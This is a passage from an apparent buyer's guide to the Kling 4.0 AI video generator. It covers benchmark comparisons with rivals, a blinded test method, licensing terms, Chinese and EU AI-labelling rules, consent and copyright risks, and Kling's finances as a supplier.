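Chinese rankings may not cover Kling 4.0, so it also helps to check the version number. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) reports an image-to-video ranking by the benchmark SuperCLUE, updated on 23 October, in which Kling V3 Pro tied with Seedance 2.5 for third place among Chinese models. SuperCLUE gave zero points for any prompt a model couldn't complete, and Seedance lost points because of restrictions such as those on real people. Seedance's score of 64.63 therefore reflects uncompleted prompts as well as video quality, and may understate the quality of the videos it does produce.

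### What the main rivals can do

Seedance 2.5 is the closest match for Kling 4.0 in its specifications. Both make takes of up to 30 seconds, and Seedance accepts up to 50 references, compared with Kling's 15. 钛媒体's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* reports that Seedance can follow timed instructions to within a second and edit parts of a finished video. In the article's test, its videos were longer and steadier than its predecessor's, but still weak on details. In November, ByteDance's Jimeng service added a 4K production process for Seedance 2.5, according to 爱范儿's *即梦 Seedance 2.5 大升级，AI 视频生成终于有了自己的 4K 生产线* (2026).

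Seedance's refusals can be a serious disadvantage. In 雷峰网's *实测 Seedance 2.5 vs 可灵 3.0，谁能让我们无痛当上视频导演？*, testers tried to give a television drama a happy ending. Seedance rejected their reference image because it resembled a public figure. When they removed the image, it stopped the video because of copyrighted elements. Kling 3.0 completed the scene. Users may not have the right to publish such a video, but a team with properly licensed footage could lose time to refusals like these.

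A single score for "quality" can hide a trade-off between polish and clarity. The same testers asked both models for a 15-second explainer about an AI agent program, presented by a cartoon crayfish. Seedance made the more polished video, with a very consistent crayfish, but viewers would have learned little about the program. Kling 3.0 followed the storyboard more closely and made the subject clear, though it misspelled "Skill".

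Vidu Q4 Preview accepts 15 reference images and three audio samples, according to 钛媒体, but its takes last at most 16 seconds. It suits product shots and short scenes, especially given its price. Wan 3.0 allows 30 seconds and was best at copying the props at the melon stall, so it is worth testing for product ads even though it did badly on the cradle.

### A test a buyer can run

The kettle manufacturer needs to know how often each model produces a usable clip of its kettles, rather than which model is best in general. Twenty prompts with three takes each are enough for a reasonable first estimate.

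1. **Write the prompts before seeing any results.** They should come from real planned videos and include a few difficult ones. At least five should use the full 30 seconds, because the public rankings don't cover that length. Each prompt needs a short list of requirements that a usable clip must meet.
2. **Use the same inputs for every model.** The wording, references, resolution and length should stay fixed. Only the notation for references should change between platforms. It's best to test on the platform that will do the real work.
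3. **Make three takes of each prompt and keep them all.** A refusal or technical failure counts as a failed take. Nobody should reword a prompt halfway through for one model only.
4. **Hide the labels.** Someone who won't be scoring gives the files random numbers, covers any watermarks on the viewing copies and evens out the loudness. A few takes should appear twice, to check whether reviewers give them the same scores.
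5. **Have two people score the takes separately.** If they often disagree about which clips are usable, the requirements are too vague.

If five prompts run for 30 seconds and the other 15 for 10, each model has to generate 900 seconds of video. For Kling 4.0, that would cost about $180 to $200 at the 1080p price estimated earlier.

Making one take of each prompt is a cheaper way to start. If all 20 fail, the true success rate is probably below 14%, because a model with a higher rate would fail 20 times in a row less than 5% of the time. The manufacturer can then drop that model or rewrite the prompts for every model.

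The reviewers should score five things separately.

| Score | How to measure it | Example from the kettle scene |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Count the requested actions that happen in the right order | She turns off the flame before lifting the kettle |
| Identity | Compare stills from the start, middle and end with the references | The handle and spout keep their shape |
| Movement | Count physical errors, and note anything that should move but doesn't | Water leaves the spout and the mug fills |
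| Sound | Check the words and accent, and count the frames between an event and its sound | The whistle fades after the flame goes out |
| Speed | Time each request from submission to finished download | The queue counts towards the total |

Averaging these scores would be a mistake because a beautiful clip with the wrong handle is useless to the manufacturer. A usable clip has to meet the minimum for every requirement. Speed is different because a slow take can still be usable, but the median and slowest times are both worth recording, since a deadline may depend on the slowest.

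Sound needs more than one measurement, because a single overall mark could easily hide speech that is hard to understand. *VABench* (Hua, 2026), a benchmark for video with sound, tested an older Kling model in two combinations, apparently with the soundtrack made by a separate program. Both combinations scored 3.84 for artistry, slightly above Google's Veo 3 at 3.83, but only 2.05 and 2.22 for clarity of speech, against Veo 3's 2.55.

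The timing of the sound is easy to check in an editing program. At 24 frames per second, a sound that starts three frames after the visible event is an eighth of a second late. A kettle touching a table is a good test because both the contact and the sound have a clear beginning. For speech, the reviewers can check that the lips close on sounds such as "b", "p" and "m".

For the 30-second takes, the reviewers should also write down when the first serious fault occurs. If most of these faults come after second 20, the manufacturer can switch to 20-second takes and a cut. If the faults are spread evenly, drift is probably not the main problem, and shorter takes will help only because there is less time for faults to occur.

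### Reading the results

Suppose 36 of Kling's 60 takes are usable, a success rate of 60%. If all the takes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 47% to 72%. But three takes of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than three different prompts. A common correction gives the effective number of takes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

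Here $n$ is the total number of takes, $m$ is the number per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between takes of the same prompt. With $n=60$, $m=3$ and $\rho=0.5$, the 60 takes give as much information as 30 independent ones, so the interval widens to about 41% to 77%. To narrow it, the manufacturer should add new prompts rather than more takes of the existing ones.

The simplest way to compare two models is to count the prompts on which each produced more usable takes. Suppose Kling wins 13 prompts, Seedance wins five and two are tied. If the ties are left out, two equally good models would produce a split of 13–5 or wider about 10% of the time. This result is a reasonable basis for choosing Kling if it is also cheaper, but not for claiming that it is better. A split of 14–4 would be stronger evidence, because equally good models would produce one that wide or wider only about 3% of the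 time.

Small differences are much harder to measure. It takes at least 600 comparisons to distinguish a true win rate of 54% from 50%, and about twice as many to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The manufacturer has no reason to run that many. If 20 prompts don't show a clear difference between two models, price, speed and the number of refusals are better grounds for choosing between them.

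The prompts and scores are worth keeping. When Kling updates the model or the platform changes its settings, the manufacturer can run the same prompts again and mix the new takes with the old ones, with the labels hidden.

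## Checks on likeness, copyright and labelling before publication

A clip that passes every quality test can still be unlawful to publish. The kettle manufacturer needs permission from the people who appear in its references and from anyone who holds rights in them. It also needs Kling's permission to use the clip commercially and, in many countries, must label the clip as AI-generated.

### Who may use the output commercially

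Under Kling AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 21 April, Kling claims no ownership of users' inputs or outputs, and users own both as far as the applicable law recognises such rights. In the United States, copyright protects only human authorship, so the manufacturer could own its script, photographs and edit but be unable to stop a competitor from copying an unedited take.

Owning a video doesn't automatically give you the right to advertise with it. The general terms forbid commercial use without Kling's written permission. Kling AI's *Terms of Paid Service* (2026) give members that permission and override the general terms if the two conflict.

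| Customer | Commercial use | Kling's brand watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Free user | Only with written permission | Must stay |
| Non-member who buys credits | No general permission | Must stay |
| Member | Allowed, except to develop or offer competing products | May be removed |
| API customer | Depends on the API contract | Off by default in Kling 3.0 |

Anyone can buy credits without a membership, but commercial use is a membership benefit, and members lose their benefits when their subscription expires. The wording doesn't make clear whether a former member can keep running an advertisement made earlier. A company planning a long campaign should get Kling's answer in writing.

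Kling's general terms forbid building the service into another product, which is what API customers usually do, so the API contract has to override them. Kling AI's *Terms of API Paid Service* (2024) prevail over the general terms, but they name Lohas Games Pte Ltd as the supplier, whereas the 2026 documents name Kling AI Pte. Ltd. A buyer should ask for the latest version and check that it covers both integration and advertising. Customers who buy through a reseller still need to check Kling's terms. Apiframe's *Kling API*, for example, refers customers to those terms for commercial use.

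### What Kling may do with uploads

Users give Kling a broad licence to their inputs and outputs. It covers public display, promotion, derivative works and training Kling's models, and Kling may license the material to third parties for promotion or product development. A user can revoke the permission by email, but the clause only covers Kling "continuing" to use the content, so it may not undo past training. Adobe's contract rules out training on Firefly users' content.

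Kling also treats uploads as non-confidential and tells users not to upload anything they consider confidential. A manufacturer should therefore not upload photographs of an unreleased kettle unless it has negotiated a separate agreement. Publishing the finished video on Kling's site may also allow other users to download it or use it as a reference.

According to Kling AI's *Text to Video*, its API documentation for version 3.0, Kling clears results after 30 days. This limits how long users can download their results, but it doesn't commit Kling to deleting the photographs and voice samples they uploaded.

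An actor should know how Kling handles face data before agreeing to the upload of a photograph. ConductAtlas' *Kling AI Privacy Policy*, a third-party summary, describes how Kling extracts the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth from portrait-mode uploads. Kling stores data in Singapore and shares it with affiliates, service providers and advertising partners, among others.

### Which content Kling refuses

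Kling AI's *Community Guidelines* (2026), in force since 8 September, ban sexually explicit material, the sexualisation of minors, incitement to violence and false information about elections. Other rules, more likely to affect an ordinary advertiser, forbid users to adapt other people's content without permission, invent a brand partnership or imitate a brand's official advertising.

Kling enforces the guidelines with automated checks, human moderators and reports from users. It can block a request, remove a video or close an account without a refund. In the version 3.0 API, if a request triggers the content filter, the task fails and its status message includes the reason. Software should show this message to a person instead of resending the same request.

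A successful request doesn't mean the content is lawful. Kling states that providing the service doesn't mean it recognises an upload as legal. Kling 3.0 completed the television drama scene that Seedance had refused, and 数字生命卡兹克 used a clip from a *Lord of the Rings* film as a reference for 4.0. Both requests worked, but an advertiser would need the rights holders' permission to do the same.

If someone complains, most of the financial risk falls on the user. The user warrants that the inputs infringe nobody's rights and agrees to cover Kling's legal costs, with no stated limit, if that is wrong. Kling doesn't warrant that outputs are free of infringement, and it limits its own liability to what the user paid in the previous six months.

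### A brand watermark is not an AI label

Kling calls its visible logo a "watermark". Members may remove it, and the version 3.0 API leaves it out unless the customer requests a second, watermarked copy. A sample request from Alibaba Cloud turns the watermark on, so code copied from it may produce a watermarked video.

An AI label tells people or software that the content is artificial. The September guidelines forbid removing, altering or hiding such labels without authorisation. A member can therefore delete the word "Kling" from the corner of the picture but should keep any notice that the video is AI-generated.

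The 3.0 documentation for text-to-video requests lists no setting for a hidden mark, but the files may still contain one. The buyer can check a downloaded file's metadata (information stored alongside the picture and sound) with ffprobe or a similar program. Detecting a mark in the pixels usually requires the developer's own detector.

### China's labelling measures

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require both explicit and implicit labels. An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. For a video, it must appear on the opening picture and in a suitable place around the player. An implicit label is a record in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated, names the service provider and gives the content a reference number.

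A provider may supply a file without the explicit label if the user asks, but the implicit label must stay. The provider must first make clear in the user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling, and must keep a record for at least six months.

Sites that distribute content must then check its metadata for an AI label. If the metadata identifies a video as AI-generated, the site must add a clear notice saying so. If it doesn't, but the uploader declares the video as AI-generated, the notice says that it may be. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the site finds traces of AI generation, it labels the video as suspected AI content. Uploaders must declare AI-generated material themselves, so a foreign advertiser that publishes on a Chinese site can't rely on Kling alone to meet the labelling rules.

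### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Amendments in July 2026 caused some confusion about the European dates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the regulation did not postpone the transparency duties in general. It gave only a short grace period for marking the output of systems already on the market.

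| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Put a machine-readable mark in the output of a new system | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Do the same for a system already on the market before that date | Provider | 2 December 2026 |
| Tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Comply with the ban on AI for non-consensual intimate deepfakes | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |

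A provider supplies an AI system under its own name, and a deployer uses one professionally. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that the August duties apply to both.

Kling 4.0 came out in October, so as a new system it had no grace period. Even if Kling argued that it is only a new version of an older system, the grace period for older systems has ended, as Jarovsky (2026) noted on 2 December in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The maximum fine for a missing machine-readable mark is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million.

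The Act defines a deepfake more broadly than everyday usage does, covering realistic AI-generated images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The kettle advertisement probably qualifies even though the actor has agreed to it, because viewers would think she had really stood in that kitchen. The disclosure has to be clear and appear no later than the viewer's first exposure to the video, so a line in the closing credits would come too late. Works that are obviously artistic or fictional may use a less intrusive notice, but an ordinary product advertisement shouldn't rely on that exception.

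According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, content in circulation before 2 August doesn't have to be marked retroactively, although the European Commission recommends it where technically feasible. The Commission adopted guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July and has published a voluntary code of practice on marking.

The duties in China and the EU fall on different parties.

| Party | In the EU | In China |
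|---|---|---|
| Kling | Machine-readable mark | Implicit label, and an explicit one unless the user takes responsibility for it |
| Platform offering the model under its own brand | Probably the same duty as Kling | The same duty if it serves the public there |
| Advertiser | Disclosure to viewers | Declaration when uploading |
| Site that only hosts the video | No labelling duty under Article 50 | Check and notice |

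The second row matters to API customers because a design company that builds Kling 4.0 into its own app may count as a provider. It would then need to make sure its exported files carry the mark. The Act can apply even to a company based outside the EU if people use the output in the EU.

### Whether marks survive editing

Metadata is easily lost. An editing program may leave out the old metadata when it exports a video, and a screen recording never copies it. The kettle manufacturer could accidentally remove the mark by adding a caption to the empty wall.

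A watermark in the pixels can survive such changes, but a determined person may still be able to remove it. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao and colleagues added noise to watermarked still images and had a generative model reconstruct them. This removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by one particularly resilient method, while the simpler attacks they used for comparison removed at most 3%. A detector can use many frames of a video, so these figures may not apply to Kling.

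The advertiser should compare the metadata before and after editing, restore any missing label if the software allows it, and keep the original download. The visible notice should be part of the edited picture so that it remains when someone reposts the video.

### Consent for faces and voices

A few seconds of someone's speech can be enough to make a character say something new in that person's voice, so permission to use a recording isn't the same as permission to generate a new performance.

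In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose recordings had become the basis of a text-to-speech product. A company that had hired the actor owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that the copyright didn't include the right to authorise an AI version of the voice. It awarded the actor 250,000 yuan.

Kling requires users to obtain valid consent when their inputs or outputs contain someone's sensitive personal information. The *Content Policy* of Luma AI, another video service, is clearer. It allows users to upload only their own likeness or that of people who have given explicit, informed consent to its use on the platform. It would be sensible to follow this rule with Kling too.

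For that consent to be informed, the actor needs to know what the company will generate, where and for how long it will appear, and whether the company can write new lines later. The agreement should name Kling and any platform the company uses to access it, and explain the licence for training. It should also cover the saved subject and voice sample, because the company could easily use them to produce another advertisement after the first contract ends.

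People have used comparable models to depict real people without their consent. In October 2025 OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in its Sora app after users made disrespectful ones and King's estate objected. In February 2026 a realistic fight between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, made with Seedance 2.0, spread widely online. Its maker said he had used only a two-line prompt. Check Point, a security company, reported in 2025 that criminals had used fake Kling advertisements on Facebook to lead people to malware disguised as generated files.

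### Copyright claims over training and outputs

In a claim about training, a copyright holder alleges that a developer copied protected works to build its model. The claim is normally against the developer, but it could disrupt customers if it succeeded and the developer had to withdraw the model. In a claim about outputs, a copyright holder alleges that a particular video reproduces protected material, such as a recognisable character. Whoever publishes the video can face this claim, even if the developer trained the model lawfully.

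Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the Chinese company MiniMax in a federal court in California in September 2025. Their complaint centered on the output of MiniMax's Hailuo service, which they alleged generated videos of their characters on request. They also alleged that MiniMax used such characters to advertise the service. Buyers who might be affected should check the court record for later rulings.

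Disney also sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter in February 2026, soon after Seedance 2.0 came out. Disney accused the company itself of supplying the model with a pirated library of Disney characters. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised use of characters and likenesses. The refusals that testers met in Seedance 2.5 are consistent with that promise.

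An advertiser can't check Kling's training data, but it can control its own inputs and inspect the result. The safest prompts don't name films, characters, living artists or other companies' brands. Reviewers should also look for familiar logos and listen for familiar tunes, because a model can reproduce them even when nobody asked for them.

### Permissions and labels for the kettle advertisement

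Suppose the manufacturer adds a reference clip to the request planned earlier, to show the camera's path. An employee filmed the clip as a colleague carried a kettle through the kitchen. The actor, Anna, has supplied photographs and a voice recording. The advertisement will run in the EU and China.

| Item | What the manufacturer needs |
|---|---|
| Reference clip | Rights from the person who filmed it, unless the company already owns them, and consent from the colleague |
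| Music or artwork in the clip | Permission, or a new recording without it |
| Photographs of the kettle and kitchen | A licence from each photographer that covers AI generation |
| Anna's face | Written consent to a generated performance and to the upload |
| Anna's voice | Separate wording for the voice sample, the spoken line and any later lines |
| Kling's permission | An active membership, or an API contract that allows advertising |
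| Hidden mark | A check of the download and the edited file |
| Visible label | "Made with AI" on the opening picture, large enough to read on a phone |
| Upload in China | The site's AI-content declaration |
| Product claims | Confirmation that the real kettle whistles and pours as shown |

The manufacturer should keep the signed permissions with the prompt, the task ID, the original file and a dated copy of Kling's terms. If Anna hasn't agreed to AI training, the manufacturer should settle that with Kling before uploading her photographs or voice, because an email afterwards may be too late to prevent it.

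## Judging whether Kling is a supplier to build on

Kling probably has enough money to keep running for several years. A business that builds on its API is more likely to be hurt by a price rise, a changed model or the retirement of an old version than by a sudden closure. A closure is still possible, because Kling's parent is losing money and ByteDance has a much larger share of the market. Even a well-funded company can withdraw a famous video model, as OpenAI did with Sora.

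### What Kling earns

Kuaishou publishes Kling's revenue only now and then, and on different bases.

| Period | Kling's revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | Over 300 million yuan | Company figure |
| All of 2025 | About 1.1 billion yuan | Company figure, unaudited |
| March 2026 | About $500 million a year | Company figure, annualised |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Over 850 million yuan | Company figure |
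| Third quarter of 2026 | About 850 million yuan | Brokers' forecast |

The 2025 total and the March rate come from Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026), a stock exchange filing dated 2 July. The Standard's *Kuaishou Technology posts 167pc rise in net profit for nine months* gives the figure for the third quarter of 2025. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Kuaishou (2026) reported that Kling's revenue had more than tripled in a year.

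Growth since March looks much weaker. March's pace of $500 million a year is about 852 million yuan a quarter at the filing's exchange rate, and second-quarter revenue was roughly the same. Revenue rose 30.8% from the first quarter, according to *198亿到账！AI视频最大单笔融资诞生* (李, 2026), but that is mainly because January and February were weaker than March.

Kuaishou does not appear to have published Kling's revenue for the third quarter. 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026) summarises the results without giving Kling's revenue. ITBear's transcript of the results call, *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026), shows no revenue figure in chief executive Cheng Yixiao's prepared remarks on Kling. The brokers' forecast comes from a column, DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*. If the brokers were right, Kling's revenue hardly grew between March and September, although it was still up about 180%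 on the year before.

The same column counts Wanqing, whose revenue rose almost 90% in the quarter, as part of Kling. 第一财经 describes Wanqing as a separate Kuaishou platform for running AI models, so Wanqing's growth is not evidence of demand for Kling.

On the 19 November results call, Cheng said that Kling's takings had risen since the full release of 4.0. Cheng attributed revenue growth to API calls from businesses and subscriptions from professional creators, and said that the number of users and the average revenue per paying user were both growing (罗, 2026, *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*). 罗 reports no amounts and no split between the API and subscriptions.

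Takings also differ from revenue, because a customer pays for a year's subscription at once but a company normally counts the revenue month by month. A strong first month may not last, because a new model attracts a burst of testing. The full release came after the third quarter ended, so the fourth-quarter results will be the first to include it.

罗, like 每日经济新闻, dates the API's general opening to 28 October, which makes a staged launch more likely.

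### Why reports give different totals for the financing

Kling completed its first outside financing on 30 October and received about 19.8 billion yuan. Reports give four different dollar totals because they cover different stages of the deal.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $2.03 billion | Promises from the initial investors on 2 July |
| $2.79 billion | The same, plus promises from 15 more investors that day |
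| $3 billion | The maximum that Kling could raise |
| $2.91 billion | The money that investors had paid by 30 October |

The $2 billion in the title of *Kling Raises $2 Billion Amid Planned Spinoff from Kuaishou* (Qin, 2026) matches the first row, and 杨's total of $2.8 billion matches the second. *China’s Kuaishou to Spin Off Kling AI, Seek Up to USD3 Billion* (Lv, 2026) used the maximum. Kuaishou's *Updates to the Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions* (2026) reports that new investors, including China's national AI fund, took the remaining places on 31 August. *可灵AI198亿元融资落地* (徐, 2026) reports that two companies belonging to the Middle Eastern investor BlueFive then failed to pay a total of about 645 million yuan.

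The valuation of about $18 billion is the $15 billion that the parties agreed Kling was worth before the investment, plus the new money. Counting only the money actually paid, it is $17.9 billion. The investors also received a right to sell their shares back, so they would probably have valued Kling at less than $18 billion if they had been buying ordinary shares.

Kuaishou keeps about 68% of Kling. The July filing's figure of 68.33% was for the case where Kling raised the full $3 billion and issued all its planned employee shares. 徐's figures at closing add up to 68.69%, held through two subsidiaries. One of these, Lucky Labs, has 52.45% of the votes, so Kuaishou remains in control. Kling's chief executive, Gai Kun, has 3.02% of the equity but 23.72% of the votes.

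Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are also shareholders, but none has much more than 1%. Four days after agreeing to invest in Kling, Tencent cut its stake in Kuaishou, Kling's parent, from 15.68% to 9.37%, according to Kuaishou's *Disposal of Shares by a Shareholder* (2026). Tencent said it remained confident in the group, but the two deals suggest that it wanted to own less of Kuaishou and some of Kling.

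The new money should last a while. A DoNews columnist puts Kling's 2025 net loss at about 1.9 billion yuan, and at that rate 19.8 billion yuan would cover ten years, though Kling is probably spending much more now. Kling also has to buy several companies from Kuaishou at appraised prices, while Kuaishou puts new capital into Kling, so it isn't clear how much of the cash will go towards the model.

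### The buy-back obligation

The investors can require Kling to buy back their shares if it hasn't listed on a stock exchange by 30 October 2031, or by an earlier agreed date. They can also do so if Kling misses the nine-month deadline for its restructuring, which falls in about July 2027. By then, Kling has to finish buying its overseas operating company, obtain a telecoms licence and register its AI models with the authorities where the law requires it. Investors with a majority of the group's votes can extend the restructuring deadline.

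The price is the original investment plus 8% simple interest a year, adjusted for dividends. Leaving dividends aside, for an investment $I$ held for $t$ years:

$$\text{buy-back price}=I\,(1+0.08\,t)$$

If every investor sold their shares back after nine months, Kling would owe about 21 billion yuan. After five years, it would owe 27.7 billion yuan, equal to about eight years of revenue at the second quarter's rate. Kling and its group companies are liable for the payment.

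A full buy-back in 2027 seems unlikely, because investors who still believed in Kling would have little reason to force one over a late licence. The obligation is most dangerous if Kling is doing badly, because investors would then be more eager to leave, and Kling might have to raise prices or spend less on computing to pay them.

The restructuring could affect customers sooner, because it moves assets and contracts between companies. It may be why Kling's 2024 API terms and its 2026 documents name different suppliers. A customer should know which company is obliged to provide the service and whether Kling can transfer the contract without the customer's consent.

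### Kuaishou's losses and Kling's computing power

Kuaishou made a net loss of 960 million yuan in the third quarter, down from a profit of 4.5 billion a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). Revenue fell 11.1% to 31.6 billion yuan, and the shares dropped 11.3% the next day. The operating result, which leaves out items such as tax, went from a profit of 5.3 billion yuan to a loss of 635 million, according to 财闻's *万擎收入环比增长近90%，快手的AI开始“卖铲子”了* (2026).

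AI is only part of the cause, as advertising revenue also fell by 11.1% and live-streaming revenue by 19%. Spending on research and development rose 42% to 5.2 billion yuan, and DoNews' columnist believes almost all of the increase went on training large models and computing.

Kuaishou isn't about to run out of money. By its own measure it had 127.2 billion yuan of available funds at the end of September, almost five times its planned capital spending for 2026. It could still spend less on Kling if its main business keeps shrinking, and it expects revenue and profit to remain under pressure in the fourth quarter.

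Kling is changing how it pays for computing. Kuaishou planned to invest 26 billion yuan this year, up from about 11 billion in 2025, mainly in computing for Kling and other large models. According to 每日经济新闻, most of that money was spent in the first half, and Kling will now add capacity through rental and other flexible arrangements.

Renting computers lets Kling add more when demand rises without paying for them all in advance. However, Kling then depends on the owner's prices and may struggle to get enough capacity when other AI companies also want more. API customers would see longer queues or higher prices as a result, so generation times are worth recording even after the initial test.

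### Departures and listing plans

Li Han, who was in charge of Kling's underlying models and algorithms, reportedly left in November after less than five months in the job. DoNews' columnist also reports that Zhang Di, who laid Kling's technical foundations, left last year, and that two other researchers, Wang Xintao and Wang Meng, left in August. Gai Kun became chief executive only on 30 September.

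Losing developers won't make Kling 4.0 worse, but it might delay the next version or change its direction. It is therefore risky to base a product on the expectation that Kling will fix a particular weakness, such as its sound.

According to unnamed sources cited by 徐, Kling may list in Hong Kong as early as 2027 and raise at least $1 billion, and it has chosen CICC, Goldman Sachs and UBS to manage the sale. Kling hasn't responded. When similar reports appeared in May, Kuaishou's *Voluntary Announcement* (2026) confirmed only that the board was considering a restructuring and outside financing. But the buy-back terms give Kling a strong reason to list by 2031.

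A stock market listing would help customers judge Kling, because a prospectus would normally include audited revenue, losses and the main risks. The listing could also put pressure on Kling to reduce its losses by raising prices.

### How far ahead Seedance is

ByteDance's Seedance almost certainly earns more than Kling, but the available estimates measure different things.

| Estimate | Seedance | Kling | Scope |
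|---|---|---|---|
| AI普瑞斯, cited in July | Over 80% | About 14% | Share of daily spending, in a market the report doesn't define |
| Annualised revenue | Over $1.7 billion | About $500 million | Seedance in May, Kling in March |
| Short dramas, cited in November | Nearly 95% | Not given | Penetration of one industry, with no source |

The first two rows come from another column, DoNews' *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* (2026). Its revenue figure for Seedance is from the broker 东方证券. Kling would have about 23% of the two companies' combined total by revenue and about 15% by daily spending. The spending estimate may cover mainly Chinese users, which would understate Kling's share because, according to the column, 70% of Kling's revenue comes from abroad.

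The short-drama figure, from DoNews' November column, measures penetration, which normally means the proportion of companies that use a product. A studio can use both models, so the figure isn't a market share in the usual sense. The July figures all predate Kling 4.0, so they don't show whether the new model has won customers back.

Kling may face stronger competition abroad. After Disney's complaint, ByteDance suspended plans to release Seedance 2.0 overseas, but Adobe now sells Seedance 2.5 alongside Kling. ByteDance also plans to invest about 200 billion yuan a year, nearly eight times as much as Kuaishou, though only part of that is for video.

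Kling's second place isn't a reason to avoid it, because voters rate it similarly to the first-place model and it costs much less in Adobe's Firefly. The competition helps customers as long as Kling can afford to keep competing.

### What Sora's closure means for customers

OpenAI closed Sora, its video generation service, in early 2026. The July column on DoNews attributes the closure to high computing costs and users who soon lost interest. It cites rough outside estimates of $15 million a day in running costs, against about $1.4 million in total revenue from the app. These figures may be unreliable, since the column confuses Sora 2 with the original model that OpenAI presented in 2024. Downloads fell by 32% in December 2025 and another 45% in January, which is a clearer sign of trouble.

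A wealthy parent company doesn't guarantee that a video model will stay available. OpenAI had plenty of other business when it gave up Sora. But video is Kling's main business and companies already pay for it regularly, so Kling is more likely to retire an old version than to leave the market.

Either could affect a customer in similar ways. Suppose the kettle manufacturer has made 20 of 40 planned product videos when its version of Kling disappears. The finished files still work, but the software can't make any more. Another model may give Anna a slightly different face or voice, in which case the manufacturer would have to accept a visible or audible change halfway through the series or remake the first 20 videos. It would also have to adapt its prompts, repeat its tests and possibly ask Anna for permission to use a new supplier.

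Other customers would be moving at the same time. After Sora closed, some of its demand went to Chinese services, according to 杨. A company without an account already set up elsewhere could have to wait behind other customers.

### Safeguards before building on the API

How much protection a business needs depends on what would stop if Kling became unavailable.

| Use | What would stop | Sensible arrangement |
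|---|---|---|
| A single advertisement | Only further changes | Kling alone, with all files saved |
| A series with the same actor or product | New episodes that match the old ones | A second model, tested with the same references |
| An app that makes videos for its own customers | Part of the product | Two working suppliers and a way to switch between them |

The second supplier should offer a different company's model. A second reseller of Kling helps if the first one fails, but not if Kling withdraws the model. The manufacturer should test Seedance 2.5 or Wan 3.0 on its own prompts, keep its account with that supplier active and make sure the actor's consent covers the second model.

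Keeping a backup ready can be fairly cheap. Running each of the 20 test prompts once on Seedance 2.5 would cost roughly $300, if its price relative to Kling is the same as in Firefly. Doing this four times a year would cost about $1,200. If an unprepared switch would cost the manufacturer $20,000 more than a prepared one, the backup is worth paying for when the chance of having to switch in a given year is above 6%.

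The manufacturer should keep its own copies of everything it would need to start again with another supplier. A subject saved on Kling may not work anywhere else, so the original photographs and voice recordings matter more. The manufacturer should also keep a plain-language version of the shot plan, separate from the prompt in Kling's notation. The plan and the approved videos give a new supplier's model something to match.

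Version pinning means requesting one exact version of a model from the API instead of the newest. It prevents an unannounced update from changing a character halfway through a series. Kling 4.0 may already exist in several dated versions, so a buyer should ask whether the API lets customers choose one and how long that version will remain available. If the API doesn't offer pinning, running a few of the test prompts every month would reveal a change.

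Pinning can't stop Kling from retiring a version, which is a matter for the contract. A large customer should try to negotiate:

- at least six months' notice before Kling retires a version
- a refund of unused units if the service ends or changes substantially
- a limit on price rises during the contract
- a right to leave if Kling transfers the contract to another company
- deletion of uploaded faces and voices when the contract ends
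- compensation for long outages

A small customer will probably have to accept the standard terms, so its best protection is to buy only the units it will soon use. At the list price for Kling 3.0, a package of 30,000 units saves $420 but requires $3,780 in advance.
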